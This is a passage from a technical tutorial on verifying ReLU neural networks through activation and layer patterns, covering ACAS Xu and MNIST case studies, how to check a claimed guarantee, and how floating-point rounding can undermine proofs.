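| States of u and v | Inputs that also turn p on and q off |
|---|---|
| off, off | None |
| off, on | None |
| on, off | x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 |
| on, on | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0 |

The full signature of (1, −3) gives the wedge where u is on and v is off. The layer pattern adds the piece where both neurons are on, which contains inputs such as (1, 0). This raises the guaranteed radius around (1, −3) from 1.41 to the true radius of 2.83.

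Although these two pieces happen to form a convex set, the pieces for "p off, q off", which guarantees a tie, do not. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 1) both have this pattern, but at their midpoint (0, 0.5), q is on and class 2 wins.

Listing the pieces is impossible for larger networks. ACAS Xu has 200 neurons before its fifth hidden layer, which gives 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, combinations of states, so a proof has to treat many of them together.

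Gopinath and colleagues point out that a pattern at a layer too close to the output may be uninteresting because it covers every input that meets the output condition. For example, "p on, q off" covers every input that the network assigns to class 1, so it only restates the decision.

They took five random training images of digits that followed one inner-layer pattern and computed a box inside the convex piece around each. Images drawn from these boxes showed the same digit in different handwriting, whereas images from a single closed pattern looked alike.

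### Mining patterns with a decision tree

Gopinath and colleagues avoid the relaxation algorithm's repeated verifier calls by learning layer patterns from data and using the verifier only at the end. They learn the patterns with a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests in which each result determines the next test.

1. Run the network on every input in a dataset, and record the states of the neurons in the chosen layer and the predicted class.
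2. Train a decision tree to predict the class from the states. Each question concerns one neuron, so each path through the tree is a layer pattern.
3. Discard every path that inputs from more than one class follow.
4. Sort the remaining patterns by support and pass them to the verifier, starting with the largest.

The paper illustrates this with five inputs to the four-neuron network and the states of u and v:

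| Input | u | v | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 1 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | 2 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 2 |

The paper's tree gives "u on, v off" as the pattern for class 1. But "v off" alone also fits the data, and a tree built with the usual criteria for choosing questions would test v first and stop there. This shorter pattern would fail verification, since v is off and the scores tie at (−2, 0).

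After a counterexample, the method strengthens the pattern by fixing every other neuron in the layer whose state is the same on all the dataset inputs that follow the pattern. In the example, both inputs that turn v off also turn u on, so the pattern becomes "u on, v off", which the verifier can prove. This step never reduces the pattern's support in the dataset, because it adds only states that all the supporting inputs share.

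If the proof still fails, the method fixes every neuron in the layer to its state on one supporting input, which can greatly reduce the support. If that also fails, it discards the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues mention that the method could instead add the counterexamples to the dataset and retrain the tree, but this could take many more verifier calls.

For some purposes, patterns can be used without a proof, after only a check on held-out data. In one experiment, an eight-layer digit classifier ran as far as its first max-pooling layer. If the states there matched a pattern, the program returned that pattern's digit without running the remaining layers. With patterns that were at least 98 percent accurate on validation images, this saved 22 percent of the running time and lowered the accuracy from 99.43 to 99.03 percent. With proved patterns, the shortcut would not change any prediction.

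In *Prophecy*, Gopinath and colleagues also let the tree compare a neuron's value with thresholds other than zero. One resulting rule, which predicts the digit 5, covers 4,332 training images and made no errors on the held-out images. The rule applies to the layer with ten neurons, one per digit. It requires a value above 2,202.6 for 5 but allows up to 2,664 for 9, so it permits combinations where 9 scores higher than 5. The network may never produce these combinations, but the lack of errors on held-out images doesn't prove that.

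The proof step in *Prophecy* covers only some of the inputs that follow the pattern. The program computes the smallest box that contains all the supporting inputs, and another box for the values that these inputs produce at the chosen layer. The verifier, Marabou, searches only within both boxes, so the guarantee does not cover an image that follows the pattern but has a bright pixel where every supporting image is black.

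If the verifier can't rule out some of the rival classes, the program tries again to rule them out on a smaller set. It fixes the layer's values to those of one supporting input and, if necessary, fixes the input as well. That last attempt must succeed, because the network's class for that input is already known. In exact arithmetic, fixing the layer's values is enough, since they determine the scores. A result of "proved" may therefore apply only to one of these smaller sets, so the user has to know which attempt produced it to interpret it.

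### Layer patterns in ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues mined one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for layer patterns, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. Learning took an average of 45 seconds per layer. For the advisory "clear of conflict", they found these patterns:

| Hidden layer | Number of patterns | Largest support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 |
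| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,147 |

The paper's text gives the largest support at layer 5 as 109,417, so one of the two numbers probably has swapped digits. Either way, a single pattern covers 28 percent of the dataset, whereas the closed patterns described earlier cover about 1.5 inputs each.

The paper's table also gives a total support of 2,237,734 for the layer-5 patterns, almost six times the size of the dataset. Different paths through one tree can't share an input, so this number must be wrong, perhaps because of an extra digit.

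Patterns for the four turn advisories have much lower support, at most 2,138, partly because these advisories are less common in the data.

The large layer-5 pattern had to be strengthened before Reluplex could prove that it implies "clear of conflict". The proved version fixes the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, and the proof took about five minutes. The paper doesn't report how many inputs satisfy this version. The method's last resort would have fixed all 50 neurons, so the 48 states are probably the ones shared by all 109,417 inputs that support the original pattern. If so, the stronger pattern still covers all of them.

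A layer pattern can be used to derive readable statements about part of the input space, even though the pattern itself has no short description in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Gopinath and colleagues took one input that follows a layer-2 pattern and tried to remove the constraints on its five values one at a time, using a verifier to check that the remaining values still guaranteed the pattern. Both aircraft speeds turned out to be irrelevant. When the distance is 48,608 and the other aircraft is at an angle of −3.14 radians with a heading of −2.83 radians, the advisory is always "clear of conflict". Domain experts confirmed that this was a valid and new property of the network.

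### Splitting a hard proof in two

A layer pattern can also simplify a proof about a set of inputs that an engineer has already chosen. Call the set A. To prove that every input in A gets the advisory "clear of conflict", it is enough to prove two statements:

- Every input in A follows the pattern.
- Every input that follows the pattern gets the advisory.

Proving that A's inputs follow the pattern requires only the layers up to the pattern. The proof that the pattern implies the advisory can be reused for other input sets. The pattern is like the interpolants of the previous section, but it is a condition on neurons instead of inputs.

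Gopinath and colleagues tested this on three properties known to be slow to prove. The conference version of their paper defined these properties incorrectly, and a later version corrects them. Property 1, for example, covers distances from 36,000 to 60,760, own speeds from 900 to 1,200 and a very narrow range of headings. For all three properties, the same layer pattern at layer 5 covered the most training inputs.

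| Property | Training inputs in A that follow the pattern | Direct proof | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | Timed out after 12 hours | 1 hour for the covered part, up to 2 hours 10 minutes for the rest |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | 6 minutes for the covered part, up to 1 hour 30 minutes for the rest |

Only the proof of property 1 has the two-part form. Proving that the strengthened pattern implies the advisory took five minutes, and proving that all of A follows the pattern took two minutes.

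For properties 2 and 3, many inputs in A don't follow the pattern, so the two-part proof can't work. Gopinath and colleagues instead used the pattern to select training inputs. They recorded the states of the first five layers for each selected input and proved the advisory for each resulting closed pattern within A. They then computed boxes inside these patterns, divided the rest of A into parts, and proved the advisory for each part.

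These checks ran in parallel, so the table shows elapsed times, and the total computation could match or exceed that of a direct proof. Even so, the method proved property 2, for which the direct attempt had produced no answer in 12 hours.

### Patterns shared by most of a class

A decision tree can produce hundreds of patterns for one class. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for a single pattern per class, fixing neurons in all the hidden layers. Their rule uses a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1. For each neuron, they calculate the share of the class's training images that turn it on, then

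- fix the neuron on if the share is at least δ,
- fix it off if the share is at most 1 − δ,
- leave it free otherwise.

Lowering the relaxing factor δ makes the pattern stricter, despite the name, because the rule then fixes more neurons. With δ = 1, it fixes only the neurons that have the same state on every training image of the class. With δ = 0.9, it also fixes neurons that have the same state on as few as 90 percent of the images.

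The rule treats each neuron separately, but an image must agree at every neuron in the pattern to follow it, so the share of images that follow the whole pattern can be much lower than δ. The paper defines a relaxed pattern as one that at least a share δ of the class follows, and describes the rule as an approximate way to find one.

Geng and colleagues tested the patterns on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives:

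| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 | 1,124 of 1,135 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 959 of 1,135 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 456 of 1,135 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 126 of 1,135 |

An image that matches another digit's pattern doesn't disprove a guarantee, since the network may have misclassified it. Some of these images are also ambiguous to people. Geng and colleagues show several that look more like the digit the network predicted than their labeled digit.

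### What the 84 percent claim covers

The paper's abstract reports that the method can verify a significant region of the input space while covering 84 percent of the MNIST data. That figure is the share for the digit 1 alone (959 of 1,135 images), the highest of any digit at δ = 0.99. The share for all ten digits together is 78 percent.

For the digit 1, the guarantee has no distance limit. Marabou proved that the network labels every input that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern as a 1, however far that input is from any training image. Geng and colleagues compared this set with three smaller ones around an image of a 1:

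| Set of inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Every pixel within 0.2 of the image | Counterexamples from three other classes |
| Within 0.2, and follows the δ = 1 pattern | Only two of the nine other classes ruled out |
| Within 0.2, and follows the δ = 0.99 pattern | All nine ruled out |
| Follows the δ = 0.99 pattern, at any distance | All nine ruled out |

The proofs for other digits include a distance limit. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images for which a change of at most 0.05 per pixel could alter the label. When they considered only inputs that also follow the δ = 0.99 pattern, the verifier proved the label for all seven images within that limit, and for six of them when the limit was 0.3.

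The exception was an image of a 9. The verifier found an input within 0.3 of it that follows the pattern for 9 but scores at least as high for 4, so the network doesn't label it as a 9. Following the δ = 0.99 pattern for 9 therefore doesn't alone guarantee that label, and the result for the digit 1 doesn't extend to all ten digits.

They also proved that no input can follow the δ = 0.99 patterns of two digits at once. With δ = 1, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits. Even separate patterns don't guarantee the class, since an input can follow only the pattern for 9 and still get the label 4.

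The CIFAR-10 results are weaker because each proof has a distance limit and rules out only one of the nine other classes. With δ = 0.9, the verifier succeeded for six of seven images at a distance of 0.012 per pixel and for three at 0.12.

### Removing neurons from a class pattern

With δ = 0.99, the patterns for the digits 0, 1 and 4 fix between 712 and 751 neurons in a network with four layers of 256. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues tried to find which of these neurons a proof needs. They compared three methods:

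- **Coarsen** frees neurons one at a time, as the relaxation algorithm does, but it tests neurons in every layer, and the result doesn't have to be closed.
- **StochCoarsen** frees a random group of neurons at once and keeps the change if the proof succeeds.
- **OptAdvPrune** attacks the network to find misclassified inputs. It keeps the neurons whose states on these inputs differ from the class pattern, frees the rest, and calls the verifier only at the end.

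OptAdvPrune relies on the fact that a valid pattern must exclude every misclassified input. For each such input, the pattern must fix at least one neuron to a state that differs from its state on that input. But attacks don't find every misclassified input, so the neurons OptAdvPrune keeps may not be enough for a proof.

The table shows the results for one class of a breast cancer classifier, which has four layers of 32 neurons, and for the digit 1:

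| Method | Cancer: neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test cases covered | Digit 1: neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original class pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.40% | 745 | 1 | 70.11% |
| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.35% | 491 | 745 | 98.59% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.34% | 559 | 27 | 93.68% |
| OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.37% | 630 | 18 | 85.51% |

Coarsen gives the widest cover but needs one verifier call for each neuron in the original pattern. Each call is limited to five minutes, and the neuron stays fixed if time runs out. The cancer test set is small, and the rise from 81.40 to 95.35 percent would correspond to an increase from 35 to 41 cases out of 43.

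StochCoarsen needs far fewer calls in these experiments, but it stops before the pattern is minimal. Geng and colleagues prove that it can find a minimal pattern of s neurons in a network of N neurons with a number of calls proportional to s × log N. For the digit 1, s × log N is over 3,000, more than the 745 calls that Coarsen makes, so the theorem doesn't explain why StochCoarsen needs fewer calls here.

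The paper describes the neurons that OptAdvPrune selects as an upper bound on those that matter, but the cancer results contradict this. OptAdvPrune's initial selection of 43 neurons included only 25 of the 31 in Coarsen's pattern.

The digit results also have problems. The original pattern for 1 covers 70 percent of the test images here, compared with 84 percent in the 2022 paper at the same δ. The appendix repeats pattern sizes for different digits. It also reports that coverage for the digit 2 fell from 80.51 to 71.32 percent after OptAdvPrune freed some neurons, which is impossible because freeing neurons can't exclude an input.

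Geng and colleagues also accept a pattern as valid when its proof holds only within a set distance of a reference image. They don't say whether the digit proofs had such a limit. If so, an image could follow the pattern and count as covered even though no proof applies to it.

The paper opens with an ACAS Xu illustration, which shows how much of the "weak left" area each approach covers in a head-on encounter:

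| Source of the guarantee | Share of the area covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference inputs | 4.23% |
| Patterns from the three inputs and their neighbourhoods | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole area | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after freeing neurons | 32.43% |

Most of the increase comes from learning the pattern from the whole area instead of three inputs. Freeing neurons adds only about six percentage points. Comparing the first and last rows also favors patterns, because the boxes had only three reference inputs and more boxes would cover more of the area. Even the best pattern leaves two-thirds of the area uncovered.

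### Wider cover and harder proofs

A pattern with many free neurons is harder to prove, but one proof can cover many inputs. For the digit 1, the δ = 0.99 pattern leaves 279 of 1,024 neurons free, and a single verified pattern covers 959 test images. In ACAS Xu, proving the large layer-5 pattern took about five minutes, whereas proving the 3,600 closed patterns took about 60 hours of computation. If many inputs need a guarantee, it makes sense to try a shared pattern first and prove individual regions only for the inputs it doesn't cover.

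A program can check whether a new input follows a proved pattern by running the network only as far as the last fixed neuron. If the proof had a distance limit or used boxes, as in *Prophecy*, the program must check those conditions too.

Finding how much that input can change is harder. A single polytope has a simple formula for the distance to its edge, but a union of pieces doesn't. Proposition 2 partly solves this for layer patterns, because the piece containing the input is a polytope and its radius is a valid guarantee. But that piece fixes the feeding neurons in earlier layers, so its radius can be very small even when the pattern covers thousands of images. Proving a larger radius takes another verifier call on a ball around the input.

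Verification also limits how large the network can be. For VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, Geng and colleagues estimated class patterns over 8,192 neurons but couldn't verify them. The patterns rejected all the adversarial images they generated, which is useful evidence for a monitoring program but not a guarantee.

Geng and colleagues suggest that their verified pattern could be a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. This goes further than the proof, which covers only how the network labels images. The pattern excludes 16 percent of the test images of a 1, and it may include images that no person would read as a 1.

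## Checking a claimed guarantee

A claimed region consists of a list of inequalities, a class, and an account of how a program proved that every input in the region gets that class. Someone evaluating the claim can repeat much of this work, because checking a region takes less computation than finding a large one. The checks below assume a network of ReLU units or other piecewise linear operations.

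| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Recompute the signature and inequalities from the deployed weights | The region belongs to an older or compressed network |
| 2. Put the starting input into every inequality | Reversed signs, or a region that contains no inputs |
| 3. Find the class inequalities, or a proof that the signature implies them | Inputs with the right signature but another class |
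| 4. Run the deployed network on random and extreme points | Programming errors |
| 5. Repeat the proof by another route | Verifier bugs |
| 6. Compare the class's lead with the possible rounding error | Classes that change near a boundary |
| 7. Trace the input from its source to the first layer | Wrong units and missing input limits |
| 8. Compare the label with the truth | A region of consistent mistakes |

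### Recomputing the region

A region is valid only for the exact weights used to derive it, so the check should start from the file that the deployed system loads. The checker runs that network on x₀, records the signature and derives the inequalities again. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change its meaning, so the claimed and newly derived inequalities need the same scaling before they are compared.

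Compression is one reason the lists may differ. Engineers often quantise a trained network, which means rounding its weights to a few fixed levels to save memory and time. Suppose we round the weights of the four-neuron network to multiples of 0.25, so that −0.2 becomes −0.25 and 0.1 becomes 0. On (5, 2), the original network predicts class 1, with scores of 0.1 and −0.1. In the rounded network, p and q are both off and the scores tie at zero. A region that is correct for the original network can therefore be wrong for the compressed one.

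The starting input must satisfy every inequality on the list. If it doesn't, a sign may be reversed, or the limits may contradict each other, as in the ACAS Xu angle range described earlier.

The third check is for the class inequalities. If the list has none, the claim needs a proof that the signature implies the class.

Farkas multipliers make such a proof easy to check. For the toy network at (1, 4), the signature requires x₁ + x₂ − 3 > 0, and class A's lead over class B is −(x₁ + x₂). The two expressions add up to −3. If A's lead were zero or more, the sum would be positive, so A can't win or tie anywhere in the region. The checker only has to do the addition, without relying on the linear programming solver that found the multipliers.

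### Random and extreme points

Testing random points in the claimed region can catch large errors. The implementation described earlier that dropped v's inequality at (1, −1) returned the half-plane x₁ ≥ x₂. Within the square from −4 to 4, the network predicts class 2 on a twelfth of that half-plane. Fifty points drawn uniformly from the part of the half-plane inside the square would miss the error with a probability of about 1 percent.

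In high dimensions, random points almost never land in the region. A program can instead start at x₀, pick a random direction, calculate how far the region extends both ways along it, and move to a random point on that segment. Repeating these steps many times, each time from the new point, spreads the points through the region.

Random sampling rarely finds errors confined to a thin part of the region, so the checker should also test the points where class c's lead is smallest. A linear program finds this point for each rival class, and the checker runs the deployed network there. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−4, −4) and (4, −4), c ties with a rival at two of the corners. A guarantee that includes the triangle's boundary is therefore false, but random sampling would almost never test a point on the boundary.

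Testing a point just outside the region, across a single face, also helps. The neuron that the face belongs to should change state, along with any others that have the same boundary. If a different neuron changes state, the program has probably attached the inequality to the wrong neuron.

### The corner test

A box or other convex set with few corners has a simpler test. If every neuron has the same sign at all the corners, the whole set lies in one activation region. Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025), in *mPOLICE*, give a short proof:

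1. Every point in the set is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that are not negative and add up to one.
2. The pre-activations in the first layer are linear, so their values at any point are the same weighted average of their values at the corners. An average of positive numbers is positive, and an average of negative numbers is negative. Each neuron therefore keeps its sign throughout the set.
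3. Because no first-layer neuron changes state, the layer's outputs are linear on the set. The pre-activations in the second layer are then linear too, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

Zeros at some corners do no harm, as long as the other corners don't have opposite signs.

Take the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, −4 ≤ x₂ ≤ −2.5 in the four-neuron network, which contains (1, −3). The pre-activations at its corners are:

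| Corner | u | v | p | q | Class 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −4) | 4 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| (0, −2.5) | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| (2, −4) | 6 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| (2, −2.5) | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 4.5 |

No neuron's pre-activation changes sign in the box, so the box lies in one activation region. Class 1's lead is linear there, so its minimum over the box is at a corner, where it equals 2.5. Running the network at the four corners therefore proves that class 1 wins throughout the box.

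Comparing only the classes at the corners is not enough. In the toy network, (−2, −3) and (5, 2) both belong to class B, but their midpoint (1.5, −0.5) belongs to class A. The corner test detects the problem because N₂ is off at one end and on at the other.

The same theorem covers mixtures of real inputs. If ten images have the same signature and class, every weighted average of them has that class too. This is a problem for Ataei and colleagues, who adjust a network's weights to make it linear on several separate regions. If two regions share a signature, the network is also linear on everything between them, so their method gives each region its own signature.

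Linearity doesn't ensure that the output condition holds, so the checker still has to evaluate the output at the region's corners. In one experiment, a small network learned a sine curve under two output constraints, and a measured violation of 0.000765 remained after training.

Testing every corner is practical only when the box has few inputs. A box over the five ACAS Xu inputs has 32 corners, but a box over 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴. With many inputs, it is better to recompute the inequalities and test each one at its worst corner, which you can find from the signs of its coefficients. An unbounded region such as the wedge needs input limits first, because its corners don't describe it.

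### When the region spans several signatures

If a neuron changes sign between corners, the class may still be the same everywhere, but proving it requires a verifier. Relaxed patterns and layer patterns also require a verifier to prove that the class is constant. The checker should first confirm exactly which set the proof covered, including any distance limit, and then run a different verifier on the same set.

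The verifier itself can be tested on problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks are trained to give wrong answers at the planted points and correct answers nearly everywhere else. In the contest version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every task has a counterexample, so a verifier that answers "proved" on any of them probably has a bug.

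### Rounding

Proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding can cause errors in the verifier's calculation, and it can make the deployed network behave differently from the real-number function the verifier analysed. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier removes only the first kind of error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers.

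The order of additions can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes together.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added neurons to a digit classifier that compute sums like the one above and switch the network to wrong answers when the result changes. On one graphics card setup, a modified network was 98.11 percent accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 percent accurate when it processed one. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected a backdoor that responds to a change in precision. None detected the hardest backdoor based on the order of additions either, although that backdoor never activated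 in the environments they tried.

These networks were designed to be malicious, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. The certifier bounds how fast a network's scores can change to prove that the class stays the same within a ball around an input. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found false guarantees in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for balls with radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, false guarantees occurred at radii up to 0.009. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false guarantees.

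Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Test accuracy stayed at 98.33 percent, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images had a nearby 8-bit image with a different class. A checker should therefore look for unusually large values inside the network.

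### A safety margin for rounding

Rounding matters more near a class face of a guaranteed region, where two scores are almost equal and a small error can reverse their order. Near a neuron's face, rounding can switch the neuron on or off, but the neuron's output is close to zero either way, so the scores barely change. The most useful safety margin is therefore the minimum lead m described earlier, which has to exceed the largest possible rounding error in the difference between two scores.

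Murray calculates a limit on this error layer by layer. If D is the limit on the error entering a layer, the limit on the error leaving it is

αD + β,

where α is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and β is the new error from the layer's own rounding. The calculation starts with D = 0, because the input itself is exact, and ends with the difference between two scores. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

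The new error depends on the number of products that a neuron adds up and on their sizes. For 784 inputs, it is at most the following share of the sum of the products' absolute values:

| Format | Largest relative error of one operation | Limit for 784 products |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0005 | 47% |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% |
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹² % |

This limit holds for any order of additions, so it also exposes backdoors like those of Szász and colleagues. The absolute values in 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ add up to about 2²⁵. The limit therefore allows an error of about 6, which makes the difference between 0 and 1 too small to rely on.

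β grows with the values in the network, so the region needs input limits before anyone can calculate m. If the checker derives the inequalities in 64-bit arithmetic instead of with exact fractions, m should include that error too. Running the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic gives a quick estimate of the rounding error, but only for the inputs tested.

Worst-case limits on rounding error can rule out many valid guarantees. Accounting for rounding lowered the share of test images Murray could certify from 95.74 to 95.50 percent for digits, but from 46.12 to 18.90 percent for CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95 percent. The method certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

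Another option is to control how the deployed machine does its arithmetic. According to Szász and colleagues, standard bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier matches its order, precision and rounding exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error.

Engineers can also verify the network's program code directly, but current tools often fail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results on 912 tasks. In its basic setting, the tool ESBMC solved 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another tool, PeSCo, gave at least ten wrong proofs in every setting.

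### From the original input to the first layer

The inequalities apply to the numbers that reach the first layer, which may differ from the numbers a sensor produces. Many systems subtract an average from each input and divide the result by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of a pixel's brightness is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 after scaling corresponds to 0.025 before scaling, or about six brightness levels out of 255.

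Scaling is linear, so a checker can rewrite the inequalities in the original units. If the network receives z = (x − μ)/σ, then a coefficient r on z becomes r/σ on x, and the constant falls by rμ/σ. Resizing an image with fixed interpolation weights is also linear, but rounding, clipping and JPEG compression are not, so a guarantee about the network's input doesn't automatically extend to the original file.

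A guarantee holds only within the input limits its proof assumes. One proof for the three-input network of Labbaf and colleagues gave the region x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, but it assumed x₂ ≤ 4. The input (1, 6, 3) satisfies the inequality but exceeds that limit, and the network assigns it to class 2, with scores of 3 to −3. The deployed system has to reject or clip inputs outside the limits before they reach the network.

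For a quantised network, we also need to check whether the system rounds only the weights or the neurons' outputs too. If it rounds only the weights, the network is still piecewise linear, and the recomputed inequalities are exact in real arithmetic. If it also rounds the outputs, each output changes in small steps instead of along a line. The inequalities then describe an approximation of the network, and m must also cover the size of those steps.

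### Same class and correct class

A region can pass every check so far and still have the wrong label. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network classified as a 2, extracted its activation pattern and computed a box inside the region. The network labels every image in that box a 2. They suggest drawing more images from the box to understand the mistake and retrain the network.

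*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) deliberately builds regions with a guaranteed wrong class. Its method, PARADE, attacks the network many times, fits a box around the misclassified images, and shrinks the box until a verifier proves that every image in it is misclassified. For a CIFAR-10 network, it found a box with about 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images in around two minutes. That number is less extreme than it looks because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the count refers to 8-bit images, an average of about 1.5 choices per value is enough to produce it.

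A monitor that accepts every input inside a proved region would accept all of these images. The checker therefore needs evidence about the label from outside the network. If the region contains labelled data, the checker can compare those labels with the guaranteed class. Otherwise, people can look at the starting image and images from the edges of the region. In an application like ACAS Xu, domain experts can judge whether the advisory makes sense throughout the stated ranges.

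### Networks without an exact region

The method works only if every operation is linear once the states are fixed. Leaky ReLU, absolute value and hard tanh (a straight line cut off at −1 and 1) meet this requirement, although hard tanh has three states instead of two. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid and ordinary tanh do not, so a recorded pattern of which neurons are positive or negative doesn't determine a linear formula.

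Softmax attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, fails the check both because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input and because it passes the results through exponentials. The softmax at the end of a classifier isn't a problem, since the analysis can leave it out.

Over-approximation can still give proofs for these networks. It bounds each curve between two straight lines over a limited range. For x between 0 and 1, for example, eˣ lies between 1 + x and 1 + 1.72x. The verifier uses these lines in bound propagation. If the proof fails, the class may still be constant, because the lines allow values that the real network never produces.

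Splitting the range tightens the limits. The two lines are 0.72 apart at x = 1, but for x between 0 and 0.5, the upper line can be 1 + 1.3x, and the largest gap there is 0.15. Each split adds another case to prove. Kolárik and colleagues describe how their method could use over-approximation for smooth activations. The input set can be a ball, a box or a polytope, but the activation signature no longer provides it exactly.

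Current language models use softmax attention, and usually also smooth activations and normalisation layers that divide by a quantity calculated from the input. Their signatures therefore don't give an exact region of inputs with the same next word. A block with ReLU units inside such a model does have exact activation regions, but they are regions of the numbers entering that block, not of the text.

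A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. A small region around those numbers may not contain the numbers for any other text, so a proof about that region may not cover any rewording of a question. Each generated token also becomes part of the next input, so a guarantee for one token doesn't cover the whole answer.
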